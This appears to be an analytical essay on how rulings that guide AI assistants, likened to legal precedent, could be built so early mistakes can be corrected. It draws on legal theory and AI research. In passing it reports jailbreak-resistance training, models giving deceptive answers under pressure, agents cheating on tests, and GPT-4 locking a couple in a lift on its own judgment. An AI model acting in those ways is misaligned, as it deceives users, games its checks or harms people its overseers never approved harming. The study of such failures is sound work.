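A court that overrules a precedent can also say what happens to the holdings that rest on it, as the Supreme Court did in *Loper Bright*, and lower courts will read the opinion. An AI may have absorbed a ruling in ways that an announcement would not undo. Its developer can act faster, since it can edit a stored ruling without waiting for someone to bring a case. But the developer will probably find it harder than a court does to learn that the ruling was wrong and to trace its influence.

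Much of this is inference. Four designs show what an AI precedent base might look like, but none of their designers has tested what happens when an early ruling is mistaken. The closest measurements come from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and can store and reuse their past work.

### Four designs

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe a way to build a stock of cases for one field at a time, starting with legal advice. They collected 33 questions that people might put to an AI, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. In one, the owner of an online game with millions of American players asks what legal strategy to adopt, given that the company sells players' data. In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which facts would change their view of a good answer. For the game company, these included where it operated and whether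 any players were children. The language model GPT-4 then rewrote questions with one of these facts changed. In the last step of the design, members of the public rate five kinds of answer to each version, ranging from a refusal to detailed advice, and repair versions that make no sense. Any model can use the finished repository, because it is a body of text.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions guide new ones better than written rules do. Their software finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model decides which of these are precedents, and those determine the answer. They tried this on comments that three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity. In four of the five groups, past cases reproduced the group's own decisions more often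 than guidelines did, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people applied the method and by 21 to 33 points when a language model did. The fifth group, a permissively moderated Reddit community, showed no significant difference.

In this test, an answer is accurate if it matches the group's decision. Chen and Zhang assume that past judgments are reliable, and drew the precedents and test cases from the same data. If a community had wrongly removed one sort of comment from the start, a system that kept removing it would have scored well.

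A developer can also use cases to train a model, instead of giving it a file to consult. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called CADA, described in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They gave a model 500 harmful requests, a short general instruction about safety and some illustrative cases, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. An answer scored 1 if the model refused with reasons, 0 if it refused without reasons, and −1 if it complied. Training then adjusted the model to score higher.

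In a paper published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, Jin and colleagues tested two small models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering a harmful request. On one benchmark, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 44% to 20% for a Llama model and from 84% to 76% for a model called Deepthought. Both models also became slightly more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they did about as well as before on tests of general ability. The cases were illustrations, not rulings by a panel, but the study suggests that a few hundred examples can change how a model handles requests it has never seen.

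In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose a court inside the company that makes the AI. A user who objects to a response would press a button and explain why. An AI would sort the complaints. Five to seven full-time staff would choose which ones to hear, invite written arguments from the public and publish reasoned opinions. The opinions would supply training examples for the next model and could also form a live collection that current models consult as they work.

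The closest thing to case law for AI already in use may be OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) likens it to case law because it pairs each principle with sample requests and acceptable and unacceptable answers. Unlike a court's cases, these examples come from the company itself, and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

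### Where an early ruling would sit

The panel ruled that the worried son could learn when his mother last used her phone but could not read her messages. That ruling might end up recorded in several places.

| Place | What a correction requires | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model looks up | Editing or deleting a record | Past answers that followed the ruling |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses | More training, or a new model | Habits that testing does not reveal |
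| Variants and dependent rulings | Finding and reviewing each one | Any whose link to the ruling nobody recorded |

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of how AI agents remember, similarly separates the lessons agents draw from their own work into those that developers keep as text, which people can read and edit, and those that they train into the weights. Some systems cycle between the two, storing lessons temporarily as text and periodically compressing them into the weights. Darmon and Reed propose a cycle of this kind. If their court withdrew an opinion, it could remove the text from the live collection the same day, but a model trained on the opinion would keep whatever it had learned until someone retrained or replaced it.

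Caputo compares precedent with training data, since both supply patterns for deciding new cases. The comparison is weaker when a mistake needs correcting. A judge can reread the clock ruling, find the step that went wrong and explain the error. A developer usually cannot point to the part of a model's weights that came from one example among thousands, so it has to train the model further and test whether the behaviour has changed.

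Keeping every ruling as text would make correction simpler, but it may not work as well as training the model on the rulings. Jin and colleagues also put the cases in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. With the smaller Llama model, 72% of attacks then succeeded, compared with 44% when the model had no safety instructions. Training the model on reasoning from such cases, using a simpler method than CADA, lowered the figure to 30%. With Deepthought, putting cases in the prompt worked better, cutting successful attacks from 84% to 48%, while the simpler training cut them only to 79%. A developer whose model behaves like the Llama one will have a good reason to train rulings into the weights, even though they are harder to remove from there.

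CADA also penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version, so that it stays useful while it learns to refuse. If the earlier version had learned a mistaken ruling, the penalty would also make that mistake harder to train out. Similarly, judges in Fernandez and Ponzetto's model bear a burden that grows the further they depart from precedent. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty preserves particular mistakes, and since they gave it a small weight, the effect may be slight.

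### Finding out that a ruling is wrong

Courts often learn that a ruling is bad when someone who lost under it pays to challenge it. Someone harmed by an AI's ruling may not know the ruling exists. For example, if a user who claims to be a worried son is really an estranged husband, he has no complaint about the answer he got, and the wife who left him may never learn that he asked.

Darmon and Reed's button would be much cheaper than a lawsuit, so people could use it for a grievance as small as one stolen clock. But only users could press it, and those the assistant refused are the most likely to. The panel would therefore tend to hear about rulings that are too strict and miss those that are too lax. This is an inference, but Fon and Parisi's model predicts that courts drift in a similar way, towards the plaintiffs who choose where to sue.

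The sorting step could hide early mistakes too. In the proposal, the AI checks whether a complaint involves a real ambiguity that precedent has not settled, and it may pass on only issues that a minimum number of users have raised. A complaint about a clear but wrong ruling would be unlikely to pass the ambiguity test. Darmon and Reed would let the model flag cases where it is unsure how to apply its rules, but a model that has learned a mistaken ruling thoroughly will seldom be unsure about it. Staff would make the final choice of cases, but mostly from those the AI had sent them. The US Supreme Court can miss mistakes in a similar way when it leaves alone questions on which the appeal courts agree.

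Darmon and Reed point out that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. They think the board failed partly because its rulings applied only to near-identical posts, and they want each opinion to influence a model's behaviour much more widely. A small court could then have a large effect, but an early mistake would spread as widely as a sound ruling.

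Lower courts also warn higher ones that a precedent may be wrong, as the trial court in West Virginia did when it declined to follow the first flag-salute ruling. A language model applying Chen and Zhang's method cannot do this. It marks each past case as a precedent or not, and the answer follows from the marks, so it has nowhere to record that a precedent it applied seems mistaken. Distinguishing is also a weak safeguard. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of efforts to use law in guiding AI, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgements that reasoning from precedent requires. Even a model that could make them would struggle to distinguish the husband's case from the son's, because both tell the same story.

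Later panels may also become worse judges of the early rulings if their members use the AI themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in what they write, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from their users. It predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. The paper offers a mathematical model of the loop and what it presents as the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. Reinforcing a belief is a much weaker effect than locking in a false one, and the paper does not settle how the loop interacts with uses of AI that expose people to new ideas.

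That work did not study panels, so applying it here is conjecture. After two years of seeing the assistant tell relatives when a phone was last in use, members might come to regard this as obviously right. Judges have a similar problem, since they learn the law from cases they may later have to overrule. But an angry article by an independent critic helped the English judges correct their mistake about impossible attempts. If the panel, its critics and the public who write to it all use the same assistant, they may share its mistakes, and adding members will not make the panel's votes much more independent.

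### What remains after a correction

Early choices can shape a collection of cases even if every later ruling in it is sound. Suppose a panel starts with 33 seed cases, picks five important facts for each, and has a model write three versions for each fact, which adds 495 cases. In Feng and colleagues' design, the public judges each version separately, so the versions don't inherit a ruling, but they do inherit the experts' choice of which facts to vary. If nobody in a workshop about worried relatives suggests that a relative's story might be false, none of the new cases will explore that possibility, however many there are.

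The set of answers to rate is another early choice. Feng and colleagues based their five kinds of answer on how OpenAI's models responded at the time. All five are things a chatbot might write, so nobody rated the option of telephoning the mother's neighbour, which an assistant with phone access would have.

The best evidence that an AI repeats stored mistakes comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They studied three agents: one answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent looked up similar past tasks and used its earlier answers as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, whether or not the stored answer was good.

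| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer it gave | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, because they copied their own errors and then stored the copies. The driving agent's result is the most relevant to early rulings. When the researchers put errors into its initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

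Deleting bad records helped only if the agent had a reliable way to identify them. When results were checked against the correct answers, deleting records that had led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A panel has no list of correct answers to check its rulings against, so its situation may be closer to the second case. These tasks also had right answers, unlike many questions about privacy. Xiong and colleagues ran most of the tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, although they saw similar imitation in larger ones.

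In Spamann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a precedent barely changed the judges' decisions. The two studies involve different tasks and cannot measure the gap between judges and models, but they suggest that an AI that looks up its early rulings may follow them more closely than a court would.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how a deleted mistake can return. Suppose the assistant writes itself a general rule that relatives may know when a phone was last in use, and then answers a thousand requests under it. The panel deletes the rule, but the answers stay in the assistant's records. When the assistant next reviews them for useful lessons, it may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Something similar happened in the English law of accomplices, when two courts came to rely on each other's rulings without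 returning to the older cases.

They compared agents that stored the general lessons they wrote with agents that used each lesson once, discarded it and kept only a record of what they had done. Agents that discarded their lessons did better in all four comparisons. The largest gap was on simulated household tasks, where one model scored 54.7% when it discarded lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. The smallest was for a stronger model on the same tasks, which scored 96.0% and 92.7%. They also tested an existing system that prunes and refines its stored lessons. In six comparisons with a plain store of lessons, it did better in one, equally well in one and worse in four. The system also differed in other ways, so pruning may not be the reason for these results.

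The experiment shows that keeping lessons did harm in these settings, but not how much of the harm came from earlier mistakes causing later ones. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit their account, but they say these do not establish cause. They do not claim that such systems must get worse over time. The agents were learning from their own unsupervised work, whereas a panel would review its rulings, so the main danger for a precedent base is dependent rulings that an AI drafts and nobody checks.

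A model that looks up rulings also has to recognise which of them no longer apply. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) tested whether programs could pick out sentences that overrule an earlier American case. It rates this as the easiest of its three legal tests, because judges usually use explicit words such as "overrule", which even simple programs can detect. Newer benchmarks require more than spotting such words. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives a model the text of a Supreme Court opinion and asks which case the opinion overruled. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about the law, includes claims from cases that were later overruled.

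To build that part of the benchmark, *CaseFacts* used a language model to look for contradictions between claims from different cases, and the model found them in about 1% of the pairs sampled. Conflicts that rare are hard to find without many false alarms. If a panel used a model that classified 90% of pairs correctly, whether or not they conflicted, then among 10,000 pairs with 100 real conflicts it would find 90 and raise 990 false alarms. *CaseFacts* also reserves its label for clear overrulings, so it provides little evidence about precedents that later cases had only weakened, such as *Humphrey's Executor* before 2026. A panel can plainly mark the rulings it withdraws, which would make them easy to recognise. Unmarked rulings that depended on them would be harder to recognise, because a model would have no sign that their basis was gone.

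### What a developer can do that a court cannot

Trial judges in England had to direct juries on the mistaken law of accomplices until the highest courts changed it, and American appeal courts can disagree with one another for years. A developer with a single panel avoids both problems, because the panel can reopen a ruling at any time and the change can reach every user at once. Darmon and Reed put their court inside the company for this reason. The Oversight Board sat outside Meta and could often only recommend changes, and outsiders cannot retrain a company's model.

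When American federal appeals courts disagree on a question, the Supreme Court learns that it is difficult. A single panel ruling for an AI would provide no such warning, because there would be no other panel to disagree with it. A company may also be slow to reopen a ruling that makes its product more popular. Both points are inferences from how such a panel would work, and neither has been tested for AI.

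Records give the developer a second advantage. Chen and Zhang's method lists the past cases behind each decision so that other people can audit the reasoning. Wang and colleagues label each stored record with the names of the lessons that the agent had in view at the time, and keep the names even after deleting the lessons. With records like these, a panel could list every answer that the assistant gave with the phone ruling in view. Lawyers tracing a precedent have only citations, which can leave out a case that influenced the judge. But the panel's list would show only that the assistant had seen the ruling, not that the ruling changed the answer. It would also miss any influence through the weights.

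To see whether the ruling mattered, the developer could run the old requests again without it. AI researchers routinely make this kind of comparison, but nobody can replay American history after 1842 without *Swift v. Tyson*. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent the same tasks and starting memory and changed only the policy for storing answers, so they could attribute the differences to that policy. Chen and Zhang reused their annotators' choices to estimate what would have happened if the software had retrieved one, three, five or ten cases instead of fifteen. Accuracy was unpredictable with one or three cases. That is a small piece of evidence against letting a single early ruling decide a new case, since a slight change in which case comes up can change the answer.

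The panel could use a rerun to find which answers depend on the ruling, but it would still have to judge which answers were better. The rerun would also leave out people who had stopped asking because they expected a refusal, much as a court never hears from buyers who accept the loss of a parcel.

A developer has another chance to correct mistakes when it trains a new model. It can leave a withdrawn ruling out of the training, and it can carry over the good rulings because a repository like Feng and colleagues' is not tied to any one model. But McMullan and Frazier note that edits to a company's guiding document affect everything a future model learns, and this includes mistaken edits. They also report Anthropic's finding that the benefits of training a model on its constitution lasted through later training. If a mistaken ruling were just as durable, further training might not remove it,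 and the developer would have to return to an earlier stage of the model or start again. Training the new model on the old one's answers could also bring the mistake back, in the way Wang and colleagues describe.

Rulings will also become harder to correct as people come to rely on the assistant. Darmon and Reed expect businesses to pay for a model whose behaviour they can predict from published rulings. A firm that has built its customer service around the ruling on phones would then have the same reason to resist a correction as the baseball clubs had in 1953. In the panel's first months, few customers will rely on its rulings, but the panel will also have seen few of the cases that could show which rulings are wrong.

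## How could an AI's precedent base be built so that early rulings can be corrected?

Later rulings and customers soon depend on a panel's early rulings, so a developer has to plan how to correct them before the panel starts work. Law offers models for seven ways to do this. As far as published research shows, nobody has tried any of them on a mistaken ruling by a panel for an AI, though researchers have tested methods similar to some of them.

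| Remedy | Legal model | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow early rulings | Courts that decide no more than the case requires | Proposed |
| A record of what the panel knew and assumed | Reasoned opinions and legislative records | Proposed |
| Weight only after several rulings agree | Jurisprudence constante | Proposed |
| Panels that do not see each other's results | Courts of equal rank | Researchers have used several models as separate interpreters |
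| Scheduled rehearing | Statutes with an expiry date | Researchers have deleted agents' old records automatically, with mixed results |
| One human body that may overrule | The US Supreme Court | Proposed |
| Links to dependent rulings | Indexes of later citations | Researchers have labelled agents' records with the lessons in view |

### Narrow rulings and written assumptions

The panel could rule narrowly that a son may learn when his elderly mother last used her phone if she has stopped answering and he fears she has fallen, or broadly that relatives may learn when someone's phone was last used. If the panel turns out to be wrong, fewer answers and later rulings will depend on the narrow ruling than on the broad one.

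The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as Caputo describes his work, favours narrow rulings because judges can agree on a result and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about deeper principles. Sunstein thinks Holmes went wrong in *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case that upheld compulsory sterilisation, by reasoning from the general public welfare without testing that idea against more specific principles. Members of the public also struggle to agree on general principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements to guide an AI. One statement wanted AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another opposed training it on diversity, equity and inclusion.

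Narrow rulings leave most requests undecided. A ruling about a son does not settle what to tell a nephew. Sunstein concedes that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so an analogy needs some theory of which similarities matter. The panel has to supply that theory in its reasons. Training may also weaken a ruling's limits. Darmon and Reed want developers to train models on opinions because models can generalise from a few good examples. A model trained on the ruling about the son might then give the same answer to nephews and neighbours, whatever limits the panel wrote. Those limits should hold better if the model looks up the ruling instead of being trained on it.

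A record of what the panel knew and assumed helps later members see when a ruling is no longer sound. Legislatures and agencies leave drafts and reports that courts consult when a law is unclear, but He and colleagues point out that the usual method of writing principles for AI produces no comparable record. For the phone ruling, the record might state that the panel had seen forty requests and assumed nearly all the callers were telling the truth, that the assistant could not make phone calls, and that one of the five members dissented. If the developer later lets the assistant make calls, it could find every ruling to reconsider by searching the recorded assumptions, without waiting for a complaint.

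Courts seldom write this way. Katyal (2004), in *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions*, objects that they announce holdings as if they were obvious and settled for all time. Katyal finds the fear that admitting doubt would weaken courts no more convincing than the old argument that publishing dissents would. The main weakness of such a record is that people can't write down assumptions they haven't noticed. The judges who made the English rule on accomplices in 1984 could not have listed the cases that nobody had cited to them. An outside critic who reads each ruling before it takes effect might catch some of these gaps.

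### Weight after independent agreement

Caputo suggests in a footnote that jurisprudence constante might be worth exploring for AI. Under this doctrine, a panel's ruling would carry no weight as precedent until several other panels had reached the same answer.

| Agreement required | Questions that get a precedent | Share of those precedents that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One panel's ruling is enough | 100% | 40% |
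| Three panels of five | 100% | 32% |
| Four panels of five | 42% | 21% |
| All five panels | 9% | 12% |

Requiring four panels to agree roughly halves the share of wrong precedents, but leaves more than half of the questions without one. Fon and Parisi find the same trade-off in their model of civil-law courts, where a stricter standard of consistency leaves more of the law split and without guidance. For questions without a precedent, the assistant would need a cautious default, such as offering to pass a message to the mother.

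A settled line of rulings can also reinforce itself. In Fon and Parisi's model, once the share of past rulings in favour of a claim reaches the required level, each new court becomes more likely to accept the claim, until all of them do. Contrary rulings break the line only if they bring the share back below that level. Suppose the level is 80% and 85% of past rulings favour the son. If contrary rulings lower the share to 79%, later courts can decide afresh. If the share never drops below 81%, courts eventually stop ruling against the son. The panel should therefore count only rulings made independently of the line, even after the line has formed.

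The developer could give the same case to several panels that do not see each other's results, so that their rulings are independent. Courts of equal rank come close to this, but American appeals courts read one another's opinions, which can start a cascade. Disagreement between the panels would be a sign that the question is hard.

He and colleagues tried something similar with models in place of people. They took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and asked a panel of models whether responses complied with a rule. Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them each made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent. But the models may agree because they follow the same instructions, so their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right. A developer who rewrites a rule until the models agree also loses disagreement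 as a sign of a problem, and should record it first.

The main risk with separate panels is that they may share influences without anyone noticing, such as the same briefing, recruiting agency or AI assistant. They are also expensive, since five panels do five times the work of one. A developer might use them only for rulings that many others will depend on.

### Scheduled rehearing

Legislatures sometimes pass a law with a sunset clause, which makes it lapse on a set date unless they renew it. Katyal proposed in 2004 that the US Supreme Court do something similar with some national security rulings, by announcing that a ruling binds for a number of years or until an event such as the end of a war. After that, other courts could still find its reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it. He saw a possible example in a 2003 opinion, in which the Court allowed a university to consider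 race in admissions and said it expected such preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years.

Katyal argues that inertia can keep a ruling in place. A court with the power to overrule it may never get a suitable case, because challengers are certain to lose in the lower courts first. With an announced date, everyone knows to start gathering evidence. American states have used sunset reviews for their agencies, and Katyal cites a finding that one agency in five was terminated, one in three was modified, and fewer than half continued with little or no change. These figures show that scheduled review can overcome inertia, but not that states closed the right agencies.

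A simple calculation shows how much the choice of agencies, or of rulings, matters. Suppose that 40% of a panel's first rulings are bad. Each review overturns a bad ruling with probability 0.5 and a good one, wrongly, with probability 0.05. A bad ruling gives way to a good one, and a good one to a bad one. In the long run the two kinds of change balance, so the share of bad rulings is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

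| Review | Average life of a bad ruling | Average life of a good ruling | Bad rulings after five years | Bad rulings in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2 years | 20 years | 10% | 9% |
| Every five years | 10 years | 100 years | 23% | 9% |
| Every year, and two independent panels must both vote to overturn | 4 years | 400 years | 10% | 1% |

Reviewing more often corrects early mistakes sooner but does not change the long-run share of bad rulings, because it also overturns good rulings sooner. With yearly review, the panel eventually changes about 9% of rulings each year, and half of those changes are for the worse. Better review does lower the share of bad rulings, which drops to about 5% if the chance of overturning a good ruling is halved, or if every bad ruling reviewed is overturned. Requiring two independent panels to agree before overturning a ruling cuts the share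 to 1%, because they rarely both make a mistake about the same good ruling.

The calculation assumes that each review is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose instead that the panel always recognises half of all bad rulings and never recognises the other half. The first review lowers the share of bad rulings from 40% to 23%, but each later review turns a few more good rulings into mistakes that the panel cannot recognise, and after ten years the share is back to about 39%. Repeated review by a panel with the same blind spots could therefore do more harm than a single review. So reviewers should include new people, and they might decide the old case before they learn how the panel ruled, to avoid the anchoring that Schauer describes.

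Early review also saves work, because fewer later rulings depend on the one under review. If each ruling leads to two more in every following year, the first ruling has 2 rulings that depend on it after one year, 8 after two years and 26 after three.

Katyal considers the objection that a temporary ruling tempts judges to defer to the government, since they can promise to revisit the question later. A panel might likewise approve a doubtful disclosure because the approval lasts only a year. Katyal calls the problem serious, but answers that courts already usually defer to the government. His answer is weaker for a panel, which could rule cautiously in doubtful cases while it waits for evidence.

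Expiry also works by itself only for a ruling stored as text, not for one trained into a model.

### One body that may overrule

Under the 1989 rule that governed the lower courts in *Trump v. Slaughter*, only the Supreme Court could overrule its own decisions. Similarly, only a named group of people could be allowed to withdraw an AI's rulings. The AI could apply a ruling, distinguish it or report a doubt about it, but not discard it.

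He and colleagues give an example of why that limit is useful. They told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, a passenger had told it that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the ground that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. Both decisions were possible readings of the same laws, and no person had approved either.

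The main risk is that the body becomes a bottleneck or protects its own rulings. Darmon and Reed describe no procedure for overruling, and they leave open who should sit in their court. Staff would by default, but Darmon and Reed also mention outsiders, government officials and people elected by users. A body that includes people who did not make the original ruling would be less inclined to defend it. The volume of cases may be manageable. Darmon and Reed contrast Meta's slow Oversight Board with User Rights, a private body that settles content disputes under European law and reviews thousands of cases a year. Doubts about rulings would have to reach the body without passing through a filter that rejects questions precedent has already settled.

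### Overruling a ruling that others rest on

Lawyers use citators, indexes that list the later cases citing a decision, to check whether it is still good law. A panel could keep a better index, because each new ruling could state which earlier rulings it used and whether it would stand without them. The index would mainly fail when a member relied on an earlier ruling, such as the phone ruling, without citing it.

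Suppose that after two years the panel learns that many of the callers who said they were worried sons are estranged husbands. The body with power to overrule keeps the part of the phone ruling that forbids showing messages and withdraws the part that let the assistant tell callers when a phone was last in use. The assistant will now tell callers nothing about the phone, but will offer to pass on a message or ring someone the owner has named. The index lists six later rulings linked to the phone ruling.

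| Later ruling | How it used the phone ruling | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| A carer may learn when a client last used her phone | Followed it, with no other reason | The panel decides it again |
| A daughter may learn when her father last drove his car | Extended it to cars | The panel decides it again |
| A brother may learn when his sister's heating was last on | Followed the ruling on cars | The panel decides it again |
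| An employer may not learn when an employee last used his phone | Distinguished it, since no family member was at risk | The result stands, but the panel rewrites the reasons |
| A sister may learn when a phone was last in use if its owner agreed beforehand | Cited it, but relied on the agreement | It stands |
| A landlord may not read a tenant's messages | Relied on the part that the body kept | It stands |

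The index has to link the phone ruling to the car ruling and the car ruling to the heating ruling, because the heating ruling never mentions phones. It also has to record why each ruling cited the old one. If it only counted citations, the panel would have to review all six rulings again, including three whose results do not need to change.

The panel must also decide what the assistant does while the panel reconsiders the three doubtful rulings. When the US Supreme Court ended deference to agencies, it left the earlier holdings in force. If the panel did the same, an estranged husband could simply claim to be a carer. Suspending the three rulings could delay help for someone who has fallen, but offering to pass on a message or ring a named person reduces that harm. The panel should therefore apply the new approach to all three at once and restore any that turn out to have good reasons of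 their own. Where a sudden change would be more dangerous, it could leave the old ruling in force without extending it, treating it as what Dworkin called an embedded mistake.

If the rulings are stored as text, the developer can carry out most of these decisions the same day. It moves the withdrawn ruling to an archive that people can read but the assistant cannot, and suspends the rulings that depend on it. It also has to remove answers given under the old ruling from any records the assistant learns from. Otherwise the assistant may infer the ruling again, as in the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe. The developer then reruns old requests to check that the answers have changed.

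### When the ruling is in the weights

If a developer has trained a ruling into a model, training the model further on the opinion that overruled it could backfire. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models still predicted that Sheeran would beat a moderately fast runner by a huge margin. Adding specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles had won, lowered the rate of belief across six such claims only to 39.9%.

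An overruling opinion usually restates the old rule at length before rejecting it, so it resembles those documents. The experiments tested beliefs about facts, and training on rulings about what to do may have different effects. Even so, a developer would be wise to leave the old rule out of the training text and write examples that follow the new one. gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, reported informal experiments in which a denial by a credible expert reduced belief more than just stating that the document was false. If that holds up, a developer who must mention the old ruling should say who rejected it.

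Training on the new ruling also has to change the answers to related questions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether a new fact put into a model affects conclusions several steps away and survives direct challenge. Instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the model's internal workings failed to implant facts deeply. Training on many artificial documents consistent with the fact often succeeded, though not when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. By analogy, a quick edit might stop the assistant from discussing the mother's phone but leave its answer about the father's car unchanged. The developer could test for this by asking the assistant to draft a call-centre script for worried relatives and checking whether the script reveals when phones were last in use.

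Unlearning tries to remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) applies it to a behaviour that resembles a bad ruling because it is wrong only in some situations. The two models studied answered factual questions correctly when asked neutrally, but often gave false answers when instructed to please the user or adopt a certain role. Tang and Khanna collected pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same questions and trained the models to answer truthfully even under such instructions. The rate of deception on new questions fell from 50–67% to 1–2.5%.

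Simpler methods had a side effect. When the researchers trained the models to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it, the models began to ignore even harmless instructions and stopped keeping secrets they had been told to keep. Tang and Khanna avoided this by training the models to acknowledge the pressure before resisting it, and by including ordinary instructions for the models to follow. An assistant that unlearned the phone ruling might likewise learn to disregard whatever callers say about themselves, including a true statement that the phone's owner has agreed.

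The removal was also easy to reverse, as ten training steps on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception. A hardened version, which the researchers tested on a simpler form of their training, resisted that attack but used context less well, and each training step took ten times as much computation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that later training on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning. It attributes the problem to methods that mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, since further training easily reverses those changes, and proposes altering the minor components as well. A developer that routinely updates its assistant might therefore accidentally restore the old phone ruling. It should keep its tests for every withdrawn ruling and run them after each update.

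Ordinary retraining has worked well when researchers know exactly what to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten known failures, such as revealing personal information when a model should not. Each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models kept most of their general ability because the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged it. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

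A ruling that a panel has found to be wrong is a well-defined failure, so this evidence is encouraging for correcting rulings, though not for detecting wrong ones. The panel would have to write several different tests of the old ruling and keep one of them from whoever does the training, to guard against cheating. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, some of which imitated the tests in their training data.

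None of these experiments removed a panel's ruling or tested whether the rulings that depended on it changed too. A developer that expects to correct rulings frequently should therefore keep the early ones as text for as long as its model follows text reliably, and train into the model only those that have survived several reviews.

### Answers already given

An assistant cannot take back what it told an estranged husband under an old rule, whereas a court can order a carrier to pay for a parcel lost under one. Katyal raises a similar difficulty with an enemy saboteur who is still in prison when a court reconsiders the tribunal that convicted him. He replies that every overruling raises this problem, and that people rely less on a ruling if they know it may lapse.

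When an AI's ruling is replaced, the new ruling should apply to every answer from the moment it takes effect, including tasks already set up under the old one, such as a weekly message telling a son when his mother last used her phone. Strictly prospective overruling would leave such tasks alone to protect people who relied on the old law. Here the person at risk is the mother, who did not rely on the old ruling and may not know it existed. If the old ruling was harmless, a firm that built its service around it could reasonably get a few months' notice before the new one applies.

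The developer should also search its logs for answers for which the assistant consulted the old ruling, and warn the phone owners whom those answers exposed. The warnings need care, because an estranged husband might be reading his wife's messages. If the old ruling was too strict, the developer can tell people whom the assistant refused that they may ask again. The developer should not penalize users who followed the old ruling in good faith.

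### How hard overruling should be

Easy correction has drawbacks even when reviewers are honest. Businesses cannot plan around answers that change every year, and anyone who wants a ruling gone can keep complaining until a sympathetic panel agrees. Katyal answers a similar objection to sunsets, or expiry dates on rulings, by arguing that certainty alone has little value, since a court could achieve it by deciding for whichever party comes first in the alphabet. Stability is meant to preserve good rulings, and a panel cannot be sure which ones are good.

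The panel can treat each review a ruling survives as evidence that the ruling is good. With the probabilities used earlier, a good ruling survives a review 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, so each review survived multiplies the odds that the ruling is good by 1.9. A vote to overturn multiplies the odds that it is bad by 10.

| Earlier reviews survived | Odds that the ruling is good | Chance that a vote to overturn is right |
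|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 to 1 | 87% |
| One | 2.9 to 1 | 78% |
| Three | 10 to 1 | 49% |
| Five | 37 to 1 | 21% |

A single panel's vote is therefore reliable enough to overturn a new ruling but not one that has survived five reviews. If a second independent panel also votes to overturn the older ruling, the chance that the ruling is bad rises from 21% to 73%. The developer could let one panel overturn a ruling in its first three yearly reviews and require two panels after that. Under the same assumptions, the share of bad rulings would fall from 40% to about 7% in five years and eventually to below 1%.

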